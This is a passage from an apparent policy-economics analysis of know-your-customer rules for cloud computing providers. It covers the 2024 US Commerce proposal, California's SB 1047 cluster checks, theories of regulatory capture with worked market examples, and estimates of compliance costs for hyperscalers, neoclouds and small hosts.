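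Some of the requested changes would also have helped certain firms more than others. BSA wanted the department to state that the rule excluded ready-made software and software platforms that run in the cloud. This would have protected a large part of the business of companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, but would not have helped a small host that sells only servers. BSA also wanted providers to be able to let customers in before verification was complete, which would have helped any provider with automatic sign-up, including small hosts. BSA justified both requests by the need to compete with foreign providers, and both can be explained without a hidden motive.

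The associations for large and small firms wanted similar changes to the rules on AI reports. BSA wanted customers to report their own training runs, and the i2Coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on customers' statements. Either change would have moved work and legal risk from the cloud provider to the AI developer. A neocloud with a handful of large customers might then have been able to comply quite cheaply.

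### What became of the proposal

The proposal doesn't seem to have become a binding rule. AGORA, a database of AI policies, listed it as not yet enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. FR Tracker, a service that pairs proposed federal rules with final ones, still showed no final rule in February 2026 in its entry *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Nothing suggests that the department has issued one since.

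President Donald Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 order on the first day of his second term in January 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *Two Weeks In*. A new order three days later required officials to review everything the government had done under the old one, according to notes to the U.S. Code. The revocation removed the instructions behind two parts of the proposal: the reports on foreign customers' AI training and the duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers.

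The revocation did not affect the duty of American providers to verify their own foreign customers. That duty rests on Executive Order 13984, issued in Trump's first term. The Commerce Department could therefore still try to finish the broad identity-check rule under that order, although it would have to deal with the objections from 2024.

The proposal's AI reports, which BSA had been willing to accept in a narrower form, lost their presidential mandate. The broad identity check kept its mandate, even though AWS and most of the trade associations had opposed it outright or wanted to replace it with something else.

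### California's check on large computing clusters

California's bill, by comparison, had a narrow customer check from the beginning. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, mainly concerned the developers of the most powerful AI models. It also imposed duties on anyone who operated a large computing cluster, meaning connected machines able to perform at least 10^20 calculations per second and usable for training AI.

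Few clusters were large enough to meet the bill's threshold. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when the legislature debated the bill, performs about 10^15 calculations per second at the precision commonly used for training. A cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold, or about half as many if the state counted a faster but less precise mode. Even Microsoft's Iowa supercomputer for OpenAI had opened with about 10,000 chips.

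The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". Before 2027, this meant a model that took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million to train, or an expensive modification of such a model. The smallest qualifying cluster would have performed 10^26 calculations in about twelve days at its full theoretical speed, though actual training is slower.

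For such a customer, the operator had to:

- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and contact details;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- check the information again before each further use on that scale;
- record the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster, and keep records of its checks for seven years in case the state attorney general asked for them;
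- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

The fine for breaking these rules was at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. Unlike the federal draft, the bill set no criminal penalties for cluster operators, but it covered American customers as well as foreign ones.

Analysts at the California Assembly and the bill's opponents both described these duties as "know your customer" requirements. In August, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) called them intrusive and unreasonable. On September 6, after the bill had passed, the Chamber's *Request for Veto* (2024) called them "industry-killing". CCIA and TechNet, another technology association, also signed the request. All the signatories were associations, so the letter doesn't show which cloud companies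 objected to the customer check and which were more worried about the rest of the bill.

The opponents argued that operators would have to collect personal data and predict customers' intentions, and that customers might leave American cloud providers as a result. Their privacy complaint was weaker against the final bill than they suggested in their letter, because the legislature allowed operators to ask a company for corporate contact details instead of a named individual's. Operators still had to record internet addresses and payment information.

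The letter also quoted a requirement to assess whether a customer meant to "deploy" a covered model, but the bill that passed said "train". Many more customers use a large model than train one, so the opponents described a broader duty than the one the governor had to consider.

The breadth of SB 1047 cannot fully explain the opposition to it, because the bill would have spared small hosts and most AI start-ups. It also used the same threshold of 10^26 calculations that BSA had offered as an example in April, but opponents criticized it for relying on computing power and cost instead of capability, a measure that BSA had considered harder to apply. Some of the opposition to the customer check probably came from a general dislike of state AI laws. The letter argued that these issues were global and required federal solutions, and it objected even more strongly to the liability that the bill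 placed on developers.

The duty would have fallen almost entirely on hyperscalers and perhaps the largest neoclouds. By opposing it, CCIA could protect its larger members from additional work. The check would have done little harm to their smaller rivals, so the episode does not support the theory that large providers seek customer checks to burden small ones.

Technology companies were divided over the bill as a whole. California Senate staff recorded support from many technology companies and labor organizations, and opposition from a coalition of industry associations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he noted that the bill would have applied to providers of computing power as well as developers (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). The customer check was a small part of the bill, so the veto does not show how much influence the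 cloud industry's objections had.

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which focused on developers. According to the California Assembly's committee analysis, the bill required them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent threat, and protected employees who raised concerns. It kept SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster but dropped the requirement that private cluster operators verify their customers.

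## Why would a company ask for rules on its own industry?

In 2023 Microsoft asked for customer checks and data center licenses that no law yet required. Companies usually resist rules that raise their costs, so economists have tried to explain why some companies seek them. According to the best-known theories, a rule can protect established firms from competition. But a company may also support a rule to improve its reputation, reduce its legal risk or prevent a harsher law.

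### Rules that keep newcomers out

A government can help an industry in ways no company can alone, because it can compel people to obey. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, listed four kinds of help industries might want: subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures affecting substitute or complementary products, and price controls. He thought most industries would rather have limits on new competitors than cash. A subsidy attracts newcomers, who take a share of it, whereas a limit on newcomers keeps the profits among existing firms. Stigler therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry.

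The clearest examples in George Stigler's 1971 paper come from industries in which firms needed official permission to operate. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let a new trunk airline start since 1938. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for interstate certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling. Microsoft's proposed data center license resembles these cases more than know-your-customer rules do.

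Stigler also inferred a rule's purpose from its details. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound payload if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains. Trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds. If the states had only wanted to protect the roads, they would not have set different limits for the two groups.

Under George Stigler's theory of regulation, large companies benefit less from rules than their market share would suggest, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8 percent. If a large cloud provider asks for a rule, legislators might likewise exempt its small rivals.

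In his best-known sentence, Stigler wrote that industries acquire regulation "as a rule" and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A retrospective in ProMarket calls this an overclaim, and some of Stigler's evidence was weak. He admitted that over half of his estimates of what led states to license occupations were not statistically significant. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version that the economist Sam Peltzman offered later. Peltzman accepts that a rule may improve health or safety and still favor large firms, because they can handle the paperwork and expense more easily. One of his examples is the approval process for new drugs.

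### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that raises its rivals' costs, even if every rival stays in business. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells cheaply until its rivals fail and hopes to recover the losses later. When rivals' costs rise, they cut their output, and the company can immediately charge more or sell more. Salop and Scheffman also point out that a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals while costing its sponsor almost nothing.

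The same requirement can also burden some firms more than others. One example, from the economist Oliver Williamson, is a wage agreement covering a whole industry. The dominant firms relied on machinery and their smaller competitors on labor, so the agreement raised the smaller firms' costs more.

Salop and Scheffman modeled a dominant firm with many small competitors. In their model, the dominant firm gains if a measure raises the price of its existing output by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. The price rises most when customers have few alternatives. If customers would all leave at the slightest increase, the dominant firm gains nothing. An American cloud provider therefore gains less from burdening its American rivals if customers can easily move to foreign clouds, as AWS warned they might.

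### A worked example

A market with two firms shows how much heavier the rival's burden has to be. Suppose both firms rent out the same kind of computing power. Each decides how much to offer, taking the other's amount as given, and the price depends on the total. Economists call this a Cournot market.

Let q1 and q2 be the amounts the two firms sell, and c1 and c2 their costs per unit. The price is 100 − q1 − q2, so the first firm's profit is

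(100 − q1 − q2 − c1) × q1.

This profit is highest when q1 = (100 − c1 − q2) / 2. The second firm makes the same calculation with its own cost. Solving the two equations together gives

q1 = (100 − 2c1 + c2) / 3.

At this output, the first firm's profit on each unit also equals q1, so its total profit is q1 squared.

If the first firm sponsors a rule that adds a1 to its own unit cost and a2 to its rival's, its output changes by (a2 − 2a1) / 3. As long as both firms stay in business, the sponsor's profit rises only if a2 is more than twice a1. The table starts from unit costs of 40 for each firm.

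| Added cost per unit | Price | Sponsor's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 for each firm | 60.67 | 387 | 387 |
| 1 for the sponsor, 2 for the rival | 61 | 400 | 361 |
| 1 for the sponsor, 3 for the rival | 61.33 | 413 | 336 |

A large firm does not necessarily want a rule just because it can comply more cheaply than small firms, though people often argue that it must. In the example, if the rule cost the rival one and a half times as much as the sponsor, the sponsor would still lose money, just less than its rival.

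The factor of two applies only to a market with two firms. If the sponsor faced ten identical rivals in the same kind of market, the rule would need only to raise each rival's unit cost by more than 1.1 times as much as its own. Salop and Scheffman note that even an equal cost increase can raise profits throughout an industry, including the sponsor's, if newcomers cannot enter, demand barely responds to price, and the cost of producing an extra unit rises by more than the average cost does.

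### Costs that do not grow with sales

Some of the cost of checking customers is fixed. A provider has to write an identification program and train its staff whether it has a hundred customers or a million. Early theory is of little help with such costs because, as *Raising rivals fixed costs* (Hviid and Olczak) notes, it concentrated on variable costs.

If a rule adds only a fixed cost, a firm has no reason to change its output, because it pays the same amount however much it sells. The price therefore stays the same, and the company that asked for the rule pays for it without gaining anything, unless the cost is large enough to drive out a rival or keep a newcomer from entering.

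Suppose the rival in the example has a unit cost of 55, while the sponsor's is still 40. Before any rule, the sponsor earns 625 and the rival earns 100. A rule that adds a fixed cost of 90 for each firm reduces those profits to 535 and 10. With a fixed cost of 110, the rival would lose money. If the rival closes, the sponsor has the market to itself, raises the price from 65 to 70 and earns 790 after paying the 110.

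If compliance costs are mostly fixed, anyone who claims that a rule protects large providers needs to show that smaller firms would leave the market or never enter it. This is easier to imagine for a small host with thin profits than for a neocloud with billion-dollar contracts. The cost of checking new accounts, however, grows with the number of customers, so for a small host it works much like the unit cost in the example.

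### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics and save businesses money. Yandle (1983) recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some feared he would get rid of them.

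Yandle explained this with the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Yandle thought that groups seeking private gain succeed most often when the rule also addresses a widespread public concern.

In the debate over cloud computing, the Baptists would be the researchers and security officials who support customer checks for safety reasons, and the bootlegger would be a hyperscaler that hoped to burden its rivals. The comparison is imperfect because one company can be both. A bootlegger has no interest in sobriety, but a cloud provider has to defend its own network against attackers and may employ people who worry about the misuse of AI. The theory also does not establish that the bootleggers made a difference, since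 the Baptists might have won without them.

Yandle's article also suggests that a rule might ignore differences in company size because regulators like simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. If a customer check had no exemption for small hosts, that might reflect the regulator's convenience rather than a large provider's lobbying.

### Reputation, liability and harsher laws

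A company can also benefit from a rule that does not harm its rivals. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. One interviewee thought that some companies sincerely wanted to prioritize public health and safety. Others mentioned that companies want to look good and want stable rules. One suggested that large companies may back a rule when their competitors are doing something unpopular, for instance with consumers' private data.

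A rule may also reduce legal risk. If a customer launches an attack from rented servers, the victims may accuse the provider of carelessness. A provider that has done every check the law requires has a ready defense, particularly if the law includes a safe harbor. A company with this motive would want precise duties and object to any that required it to judge a customer's intentions.

A company may also support a mild rule to avoid a severe one. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that supervised railroads. Olney wrote that the supervision was almost entirely nominal, but that it satisfied the public and protected railroads from "hasty and crude legislation". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote his letter but treat it with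 caution, because it records one man's prediction and does not prove that the commission went on to favor the railroads. By the same reasoning as Olney's, a cloud provider might support customer checks to avoid liability for everything its customers do.

Finally, a company that already performs checks may want to stop competitors from undercutting it. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that large companies might want to write their existing practices into law, which would force competitors to match those practices at no extra cost to the large companies. Suppose the sponsor in the two-firm example already spends 1 per unit on checks and its equally efficient rival spends nothing. The sponsor earns about 374 and the rival about 413. If a law makes the rival spend 1 as well, each earns about 387.

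The sponsor gains here even though the law requires the same of both firms, because the sponsor has no additional cost and any cost to its rival is therefore more than twice as large. A company in this position could sincerely call the law fair and still profit from it. Whether large cloud providers are in this position depends on how thoroughly they already verify their customers.

### How to prove that an industry has captured a rule

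Some critics of Microsoft's 2023 plan feared regulatory capture. People most often associate the idea with Stigler's article, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it.

Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. They think that critics make the accusation far too readily. To prove it, they require:

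- an account of the public interest that other people could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- intent and action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss argue that a rule can benefit some firms without having been intended to. They criticize a 1987 article by the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas, which found that workplace safety and environmental rules burdened small firms more heavily than large ones and concluded that the rules were used against small firms. Carpenter and Moss object that the heavier burden could also have been an unintended effect of rules that protected workers and the environment.

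Carpenter and Moss also do not accept a motive as proof. The economist Kip Viscusi observed that once large firms had met federal limits on cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes to them. He presumed that the firms valued the limits as an obstacle to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may also survive because the public supports it, nobody gets around to changing it, or American law is hard to change. If a hyperscaler defended a customer check after paying to comply with it, the same other explanations would need ruling out.

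An industry can also capture policy by weakening or removing rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. AWS's and the trade associations' objections to the 2024 proposal therefore deserve the same scrutiny as Microsoft's support for customer checks. A critic alleging corrosive capture would have to show that the proposal would have served the public and that the providers' efforts helped to stop it. Neither is obvious, because the proposal had real faults and the government never publicly explained why the proposal went no further.

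### What research on AI policy has found

Most recent research suggests that AI companies try to weaken rules more often than they try to create them. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers' products were not yet a commercial success. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

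Both arguments are weaker for the cloud business in 2026. AI developers now earn and raise enough to commit tens of billions of dollars to renting chips, and neoclouds have grown quickly despite the cost of building data centers. Wei and colleagues also did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI, so their interviewees were informed outsiders saying what they believed about companies' motives.

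*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of 27 tactics. The most common kinds were attempting to shape public debate and evading existing laws. The articles most often reported companies or officials arguing that regulation stifles innovation, and next most often complaining about red tape.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that these counts do not measure how often capture succeeds. Their categories also required much interpretation. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 articles they identified no tactic in common until they discussed their differences. News coverage may also exaggerate the share of open opposition, since a public fight over a law attracts more reporters than a quiet request for a favorable technical standard.

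*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly observes that large technology firms have often turned existing regulation to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers against competitors. Even so, the conditions for regulatory capture are present in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names rapid innovation, the concentration of resources in a few companies, and the gap between what companies and regulators know. Officials who recognize that gap turn for advice to the companies they may have to regulate, and Microsoft offered to help governments write the license it proposed.

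Spending on AI lobbying in the United States reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), which names Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet among the large spenders. The advocacy group Public Citizen found in *Generative Influence* that the number of lobbyists working on AI had grown by nearly 170 percent in three years. These figures show how much is at stake for the companies, but not whether they were asking for more regulation or less.

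Companies' public comments to regulators seem to give them less of an advantage than critics have feared. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It found that businesses cited less evidence than other groups did in comments of equal length, and it found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators by supplying technical information through comments alone. The study did not cover private meetings, and a company can still persuade an official by describing its own experience without citing anything. The comments are nonetheless useful for judging motives because they record which changes each company wanted.

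### Three explanations and their predictions

The theories suggest three explanations for why a large cloud provider might support know-your-customer rules.

A provider may ask for rules out of public spirit, because it believes that customer checks would prevent serious harm. It sees attacks that the public does not, and it knows that an attacker it turns away can rent from another provider. Only a law can make every provider check its customers, so a provider that wants to prevent the harm has good reason to ask for one.

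A large cloud provider already has compliance staff, identity software and experience with export controls, so a know-your-customer rule would cost it little. Supporting the rule might earn it goodwill and make the law more predictable. The provider could support the rule for these reasons without wishing to harm anyone, and it may hardly think about smaller rivals.

A cloud provider may support a rule as a moat against competitors. It expects the rule to raise its rivals' costs so much more than its own that it comes out ahead, or to keep new competitors out. The danger the rule addresses can be real, which makes the rule easier to pass.

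The three explanations predict that a provider would request different rules, though some of the predictions overlap. Evidence that fits all three does not help to choose among them.

| Feature | Public spirit | Existing capacity | Moat | Shared predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Covers the greatest dangers, including those in the provider's own business | Covers what the provider already checks | Covers the markets where smaller rivals sell, but leaves out the provider's other products | All three: cover high-risk customers. Capacity and moat: leave out services the provider would find costly to check |
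| Thresholds | Set where serious harm becomes likely | Set where current practice is already sufficient | Low enough to cover rivals that pose little risk | Public spirit and capacity: a high threshold, if the danger comes mainly from very large customers |
| Exemptions | Exempts low-risk firms and helps small firms that do need to check | Little interest in whether small firms are exempt, unless they undercut the provider | No exemption even for low-risk small firms | All three: no exemption for a small firm that attracts attackers |
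| Timing | Soon, and the provider starts before the law requires it | Soon, because the provider is ready | Soon, with little time for rivals to prepare | All three: an early start |
| Enforcement | Strict for everyone, with tests of whether the checks work | Accepts the provider's existing procedures and certificates | Requires newcomers to get costly approval before they can sell | All three: penalties for firms that ignore the rule |

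Several common requests are poor evidence of a provider's motive. A provider might ask for the same rules for everyone because attackers look for the weakest provider, because it can already comply, or because it wants to burden its competitors. Similarly, a provider might oppose a broad and expensive rule to keep its own costs down, but a public-spirited provider would also object if it thought the rule would not work.

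The best clue to a company's motive is how it asks for the rules to treat small providers that pose little risk. A public-spirited company would exempt them, and a company that supports the rules only because compliance is easy would not much mind an exemption. A company that wants to keep out competitors has a reason to object. Changes in a company's support when lawmakers amend a proposal are also informative. If a provider loses interest once its small rivals are exempt, it probably valued the burden on them. If it turns against the proposal when its own duties go beyond what it already does, ease of compliance was probably important. Continued support through both kinds of change would be good evidence of public spirit, especially if the provider had adopted the checks voluntarily.

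Even these tests are imperfect, because people in the same company can approve the same public statement for different reasons. The security staff may believe in the checks, while the lawyers consider them cheap and the sales managers hope they will slow a competitor.

### A self-interested sponsor can support a good rule

A company's reasons for supporting a rule do not determine whether the rule is good. Whether Sunday closing laws reduced drinking did not depend on why bootleggers supported them. Carpenter and Moss allow for this by distinguishing two degrees of capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a rule less useful, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. They add that a rule made wholly for an industry's benefit could still be a case of weak capture,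 because the distinction depends on the rule's effects.

In the two-firm market, when the rule costs the sponsor 1 per unit and the rival 3, the sponsor gains about 13. The rival loses about 64 and customers lose about 52 through higher prices, so the net loss is about 103. Society therefore gains about 17 if the rule prevents harm worth 120, but loses about 23 if it prevents harm worth only 80.

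Suppose another version of the rule would prevent just as much harm but cost each firm only 1 per unit. The total loss would be about 53, so society would gain about 67 if the harm prevented were worth 120, and would still gain if it were worth 80. But the sponsor would lose about 13, so it would prefer the more expensive version. A sponsor's self-interest is therefore a good reason to look for cheaper versions of the rule it proposes, but not to reject customer checks altogether.

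## What would customer verification cost, and for whom is it heaviest?

Whether a know-your-customer rule would protect large cloud providers depends partly on how much it would cost their smaller rivals. The fullest estimates come from the dispute over the 2024 US proposal, and they differ widely. The U.S. Department of Commerce expected a provider to spend about 20 minutes and $39 checking each new customer. The i2Coalition, which mostly represents smaller firms, replied that banks spend $500 to $4,500 on each review.

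### The Commerce Department's estimate

The department did not know how many American companies sold IaaS, so it estimated a range of 25 to 1,837. The low figure covers a core group of providers that sell directly to customers. The high figure adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, although the department thought most of them did not resell cloud infrastructure.

It then estimated how many hours each firm would need to comply with the rule. It priced an operations manager's time at $118 an hour and a lawyer's at $157, twice the average wage for each job, to allow for benefits and overhead.

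| Task | When | Cost per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Read and understand the rule | Once | $1,806 |
| Write a customer identification program | Once | $9,440 |
| Help foreign resellers comply, if the firm has any | Once | $15,730 |
| Check 100 to 1,000 new accounts | Every year | $3,894 to $38,940 |
| Update the program | Every year | $4,872 to $39,624 |
| Certify the program to the department | Every year | $1,729 to $3,617 |
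| Handle reports about foreign resellers and AI training, if any | Every year | $4,084 to $11,000 |

A firm with no foreign resellers and no AI training to report would thus pay about $11,000 to prepare and between $10,500 and $82,000 a year after that. The department estimated that the whole industry would pay between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with set-up costs spread over ten years. The range is so wide mainly because the department was very unsure how many firms the rule would cover. For the low estimate, it also assumed that a fifth of providers already had a suitable program and would pay almost nothing.

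Much of the cost in these figures does not depend on how many customers a firm has. Even for a firm with 1,000 new accounts, the checks make up less than half of the yearly cost.

The department said little about small businesses. It judged that four large providers dominated the IaaS market and found it difficult to tell how many small firms were in it. About 99 percent of the telecommunications resellers had fewer than 500 employees, but the department had no data on how many of them sold IaaS. It estimated that writing a program would take 80 hours, whether the firm was a small reseller or one of the four large providers, and it never compared the costs with anyone's revenue. On average, it expected a firm to spend 274 hours learning about the rule, writing a program and putting it into practice. That is nearly seven weeks of work for one person, a much larger share of staff time at a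 host with five employees than at Microsoft.

The department counted only staff time. It left out software, fees to outside identity-checking services, secure document storage, and the loss of customers who would give up or go elsewhere. It also left out audits, although *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a guide to the draft by the law firm Fenwick, mentions requirements for both internal and third-party audits.

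The assumption of at most 1,000 new accounts per firm is the hardest to defend. It may suit a provider that negotiates each contract, but a host with an automatic sign-up page can open that many accounts in a week. Verifying 50,000 new accounts at $39 each would cost $1.95 million, 50 times the department's highest figure for a single firm.

### The industry's reply

The i2Coalition thought the department had underestimated almost everything, including the number of firms. It preferred to count the firms in a Census Bureau category for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, which contains more than 17,000. That is probably too many, because many of them process data for clients without renting out servers. If all 17,000 paid about $93,000 a year, the department's highest estimate, the total would be about $1.6 billion a year.

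One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification program, over 100 times the department's estimate of $9,440. The higher figure comes from a single unnamed company, and the coalition was using it to oppose the rule. But the coalition gave a plausible reason for a large gap. Providers built their sign-up systems to take payments, and those systems cannot receive a passport scan and compare it with a live picture of the customer. A provider would have to hire an identity-verification company, connect that company's service to its sign-up page and store the results securely. The department had budgeted for writing the program, but not for this work.

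The coalition's figures for the cost of a review come from a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells compliance software. According to the survey, a review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500.

### Why neither figure fits the cloud

Reviews that take a month or more must mostly concern companies, since few people would wait that long for a checking account. The same survey's staffing figures support this: nearly all the banks employed 500 to 3,000 people full-time on know-your-customer work, and most carried out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. Even with 500 employees and 4,000 reviews, a bank would complete only eight reviews per employee each month, which allows about 20 hours for each.

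A bank's staff can use 20 hours to trace a company's owners through several countries and ask where its money comes from. A host has no reason to do this for someone renting a $10 server. The survey's 31 to 210 days also include waiting for the client's documents, so they are a poor measure of the work a review takes.

The department's 20 minutes would be enough to look at a passport and check a name against a list, but not to investigate a company with complicated ownership. The draft would have required providers to identify a customer's beneficial owners and keep that information current. The i2Coalition wrote that providers rarely ask about owners now, and that many companies consider this information a commercial secret. It also noted that the draft's definition would cover people who hold their 25 percent stake through another company.

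The cost of a check therefore depends heavily on the customer. The $39 figure may be too high for a person with an ordinary passport, because software can do most of the checking. It is probably too low for a start-up owned by funds in three countries, where the banks' costs may be a better guide.

Providers and their allies also disagreed about how far software could help. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, the technology policy think tank ITIF treated verification as manual work wherever people lack electronic identity cards. It expected staff to examine identity papers and business registrations remotely, in many languages. The i2Coalition expected providers to buy the service from specialists. Specialists usually charge by the check, so a small host could avoid employing its own document examiners, but someone would still have to deal with customers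 the software could not verify.

### Fixed costs, costs per account and lost sales

Which firms a rule burdens most depends on its mix of costs. Fixed costs include connecting the software, writing the program, paying lawyers and auditors, and training staff. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce predicted that providers would need entirely new compliance teams, and called the expense "cost prohibitive, particularly for new market entrants and small businesses". SIIA also expected the costs to fall particularly hard on small and medium-sized firms. The Chamber's prediction is reasonable, but it is not independent evidence, because the Chamber's members include global cloud companies and hardship for small businesses is a more sympathetic argument than extra expense for Amazon.

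The costs per account include the check, fees to any outside service and the work of keeping ownership records current. CCIA expected that attackers would buy stolen identities to pass the checks, and that providers would need extra staff to catch them.

Providers would also lose sales, because customers may dislike handing over documents, be rejected by mistake or lose patience. ITIF warned of substantial delays in opening accounts, which would make American providers less attractive abroad. It added that foreign AI developers would not want the US government to know what they were doing with rented computing power. The i2Coalition thought business customers were especially likely to choose foreign providers, because these customers would have to reveal the most about their ownership.

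CCIA predicted that providers would withdraw many free services, including protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. They probably would if checks cost close to $39, because a free account brings in no revenue to pay for one. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) went further and predicted that most Americans would stop using domestic services that asked for so much information. The Center, a consumer advocacy group, gave no evidence for "most", but it was right that the department had not counted this kind of loss.

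Hyperscalers would not necessarily gain the sales that small hosts lost. If every American provider has to make the same checks, a customer who objects to the checks gains little by leaving a small American host for AWS. That customer is more likely to switch to a foreign provider or buy a server, as AWS feared its own customers would.

### An illustrative example

The table shows what a rule would cost three hypothetical firms if every provider paid an assumed $2 million a year in fixed costs, plus a fee for each new account. It first uses the department's figure of $39 per account, then $500, the bottom of the banks' range.

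| Hypothetical firm | Yearly revenue | New accounts a year | Total cost at $39 per account | Total cost at $500 per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | $100 billion | 1 million | $41 million (0.04% of revenue) | $502 million (0.5%) |
| Neocloud | $500 million | 200 | $2.0 million (0.4%) | $2.1 million (0.4%) |
| Small host | $20 million | 50,000 | $3.95 million (20%) | $27 million (135%) |

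The small host has by far the heaviest burden. If its business stays the same size, each new account brings in an average of $400 before the customer leaves. A $39 check takes about a tenth of that, while a $500 check costs more than the account brings in. A host facing compliance costs of 135 percent of its revenue would stop accepting small customers or close.

The host's result depends heavily on the assumptions. If an automated check cost only $2, the host would pay $2.1 million, or 10.5 percent of its revenue, nearly all of it in fixed costs. If its yearly fixed costs were also as low as the department thought, at about $43,000, its total would be $143,000, or 0.7 percent, a burden too small to threaten its business. The host would still pay a larger share of its revenue than either of the other firms, but whether the rule would drive it out of business depends on facts that the department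 and its critics never settled.

The $39 calculation also assumes a full check of every new customer, not just the foreign ones. If a fifth of the host's customers were foreign and identifying them cost nothing, the total would fall to about $2.4 million, or 12 percent. The trade associations did not think providers could tell who was foreign so easily.

Losing customers could cost the host as much as checking them. If one applicant in ten gave up when asked for documents, the host would open 5,000 fewer accounts a year and eventually lose $2 million in yearly revenue. Serving fewer customers would save some money, but servers the host had already bought would sit idle.

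Checking the neocloud's 200 customers at $39 each costs only $7,800, so almost all of its burden is the fixed $2 million. At that price, it pays ten times as large a share of revenue as the hyperscaler does, but if a check costs more than about $415, the hyperscaler pays the larger share. The hyperscaler would probably also have higher fixed costs, since it sells many more products in many more countries. At $39 per check, its fixed costs would have to reach about $360 million before its share of revenue matched the neocloud's.

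A broad identity-check rule would therefore fall hardest on small hosts and might burden neoclouds very little. A narrow rule on large-scale AI computing would cost small hosts nothing. The large difference in costs is between hyperscalers and small hosts, although people who call know-your-customer rules a moat often have neoclouds in mind, because neoclouds are the newer rivals in AI.

A rule could protect hyperscalers from neoclouds only by imposing fixed costs on neoclouds or reducing their sales. Fixed costs would help a hyperscaler only if they closed a neocloud or kept a newcomer out. An established neocloud is unlikely to close over 0.4 percent of its revenue, but a newcomer with $10 million in revenue would pay at least 20 percent, like the small host. The newcomer's case is the strongest form of the moat argument on costs alone, though a newcomer also has to pay for AI chips and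 a place to run them, and $2 million may be a small part of what it needs to raise.

### How few customers do neoclouds have?

The example gives the neocloud only 200 customers, and real neoclouds also depend on a few large buyers. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that in the quarter ending in September 2026, the largest customer accounted for 30 percent of revenue at CoreWeave and 33 percent at Nebius. Companies may identify such customers only by a letter in their filings, so the figures do not show who the buyers were.

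CoreWeave's total revenue that quarter was $3.66 billion (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*), so its largest customer paid about $1.1 billion. Even at $4,500, the top of the banks' range, a review of that customer would cost about 0.0004 percent of that payment.

CoreWeave also has its own strong reasons to know its main customers, because they help finance it. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) reports that customers paid $2.1 billion in advance during the quarter, and puts expected prepayments at $9 billion.

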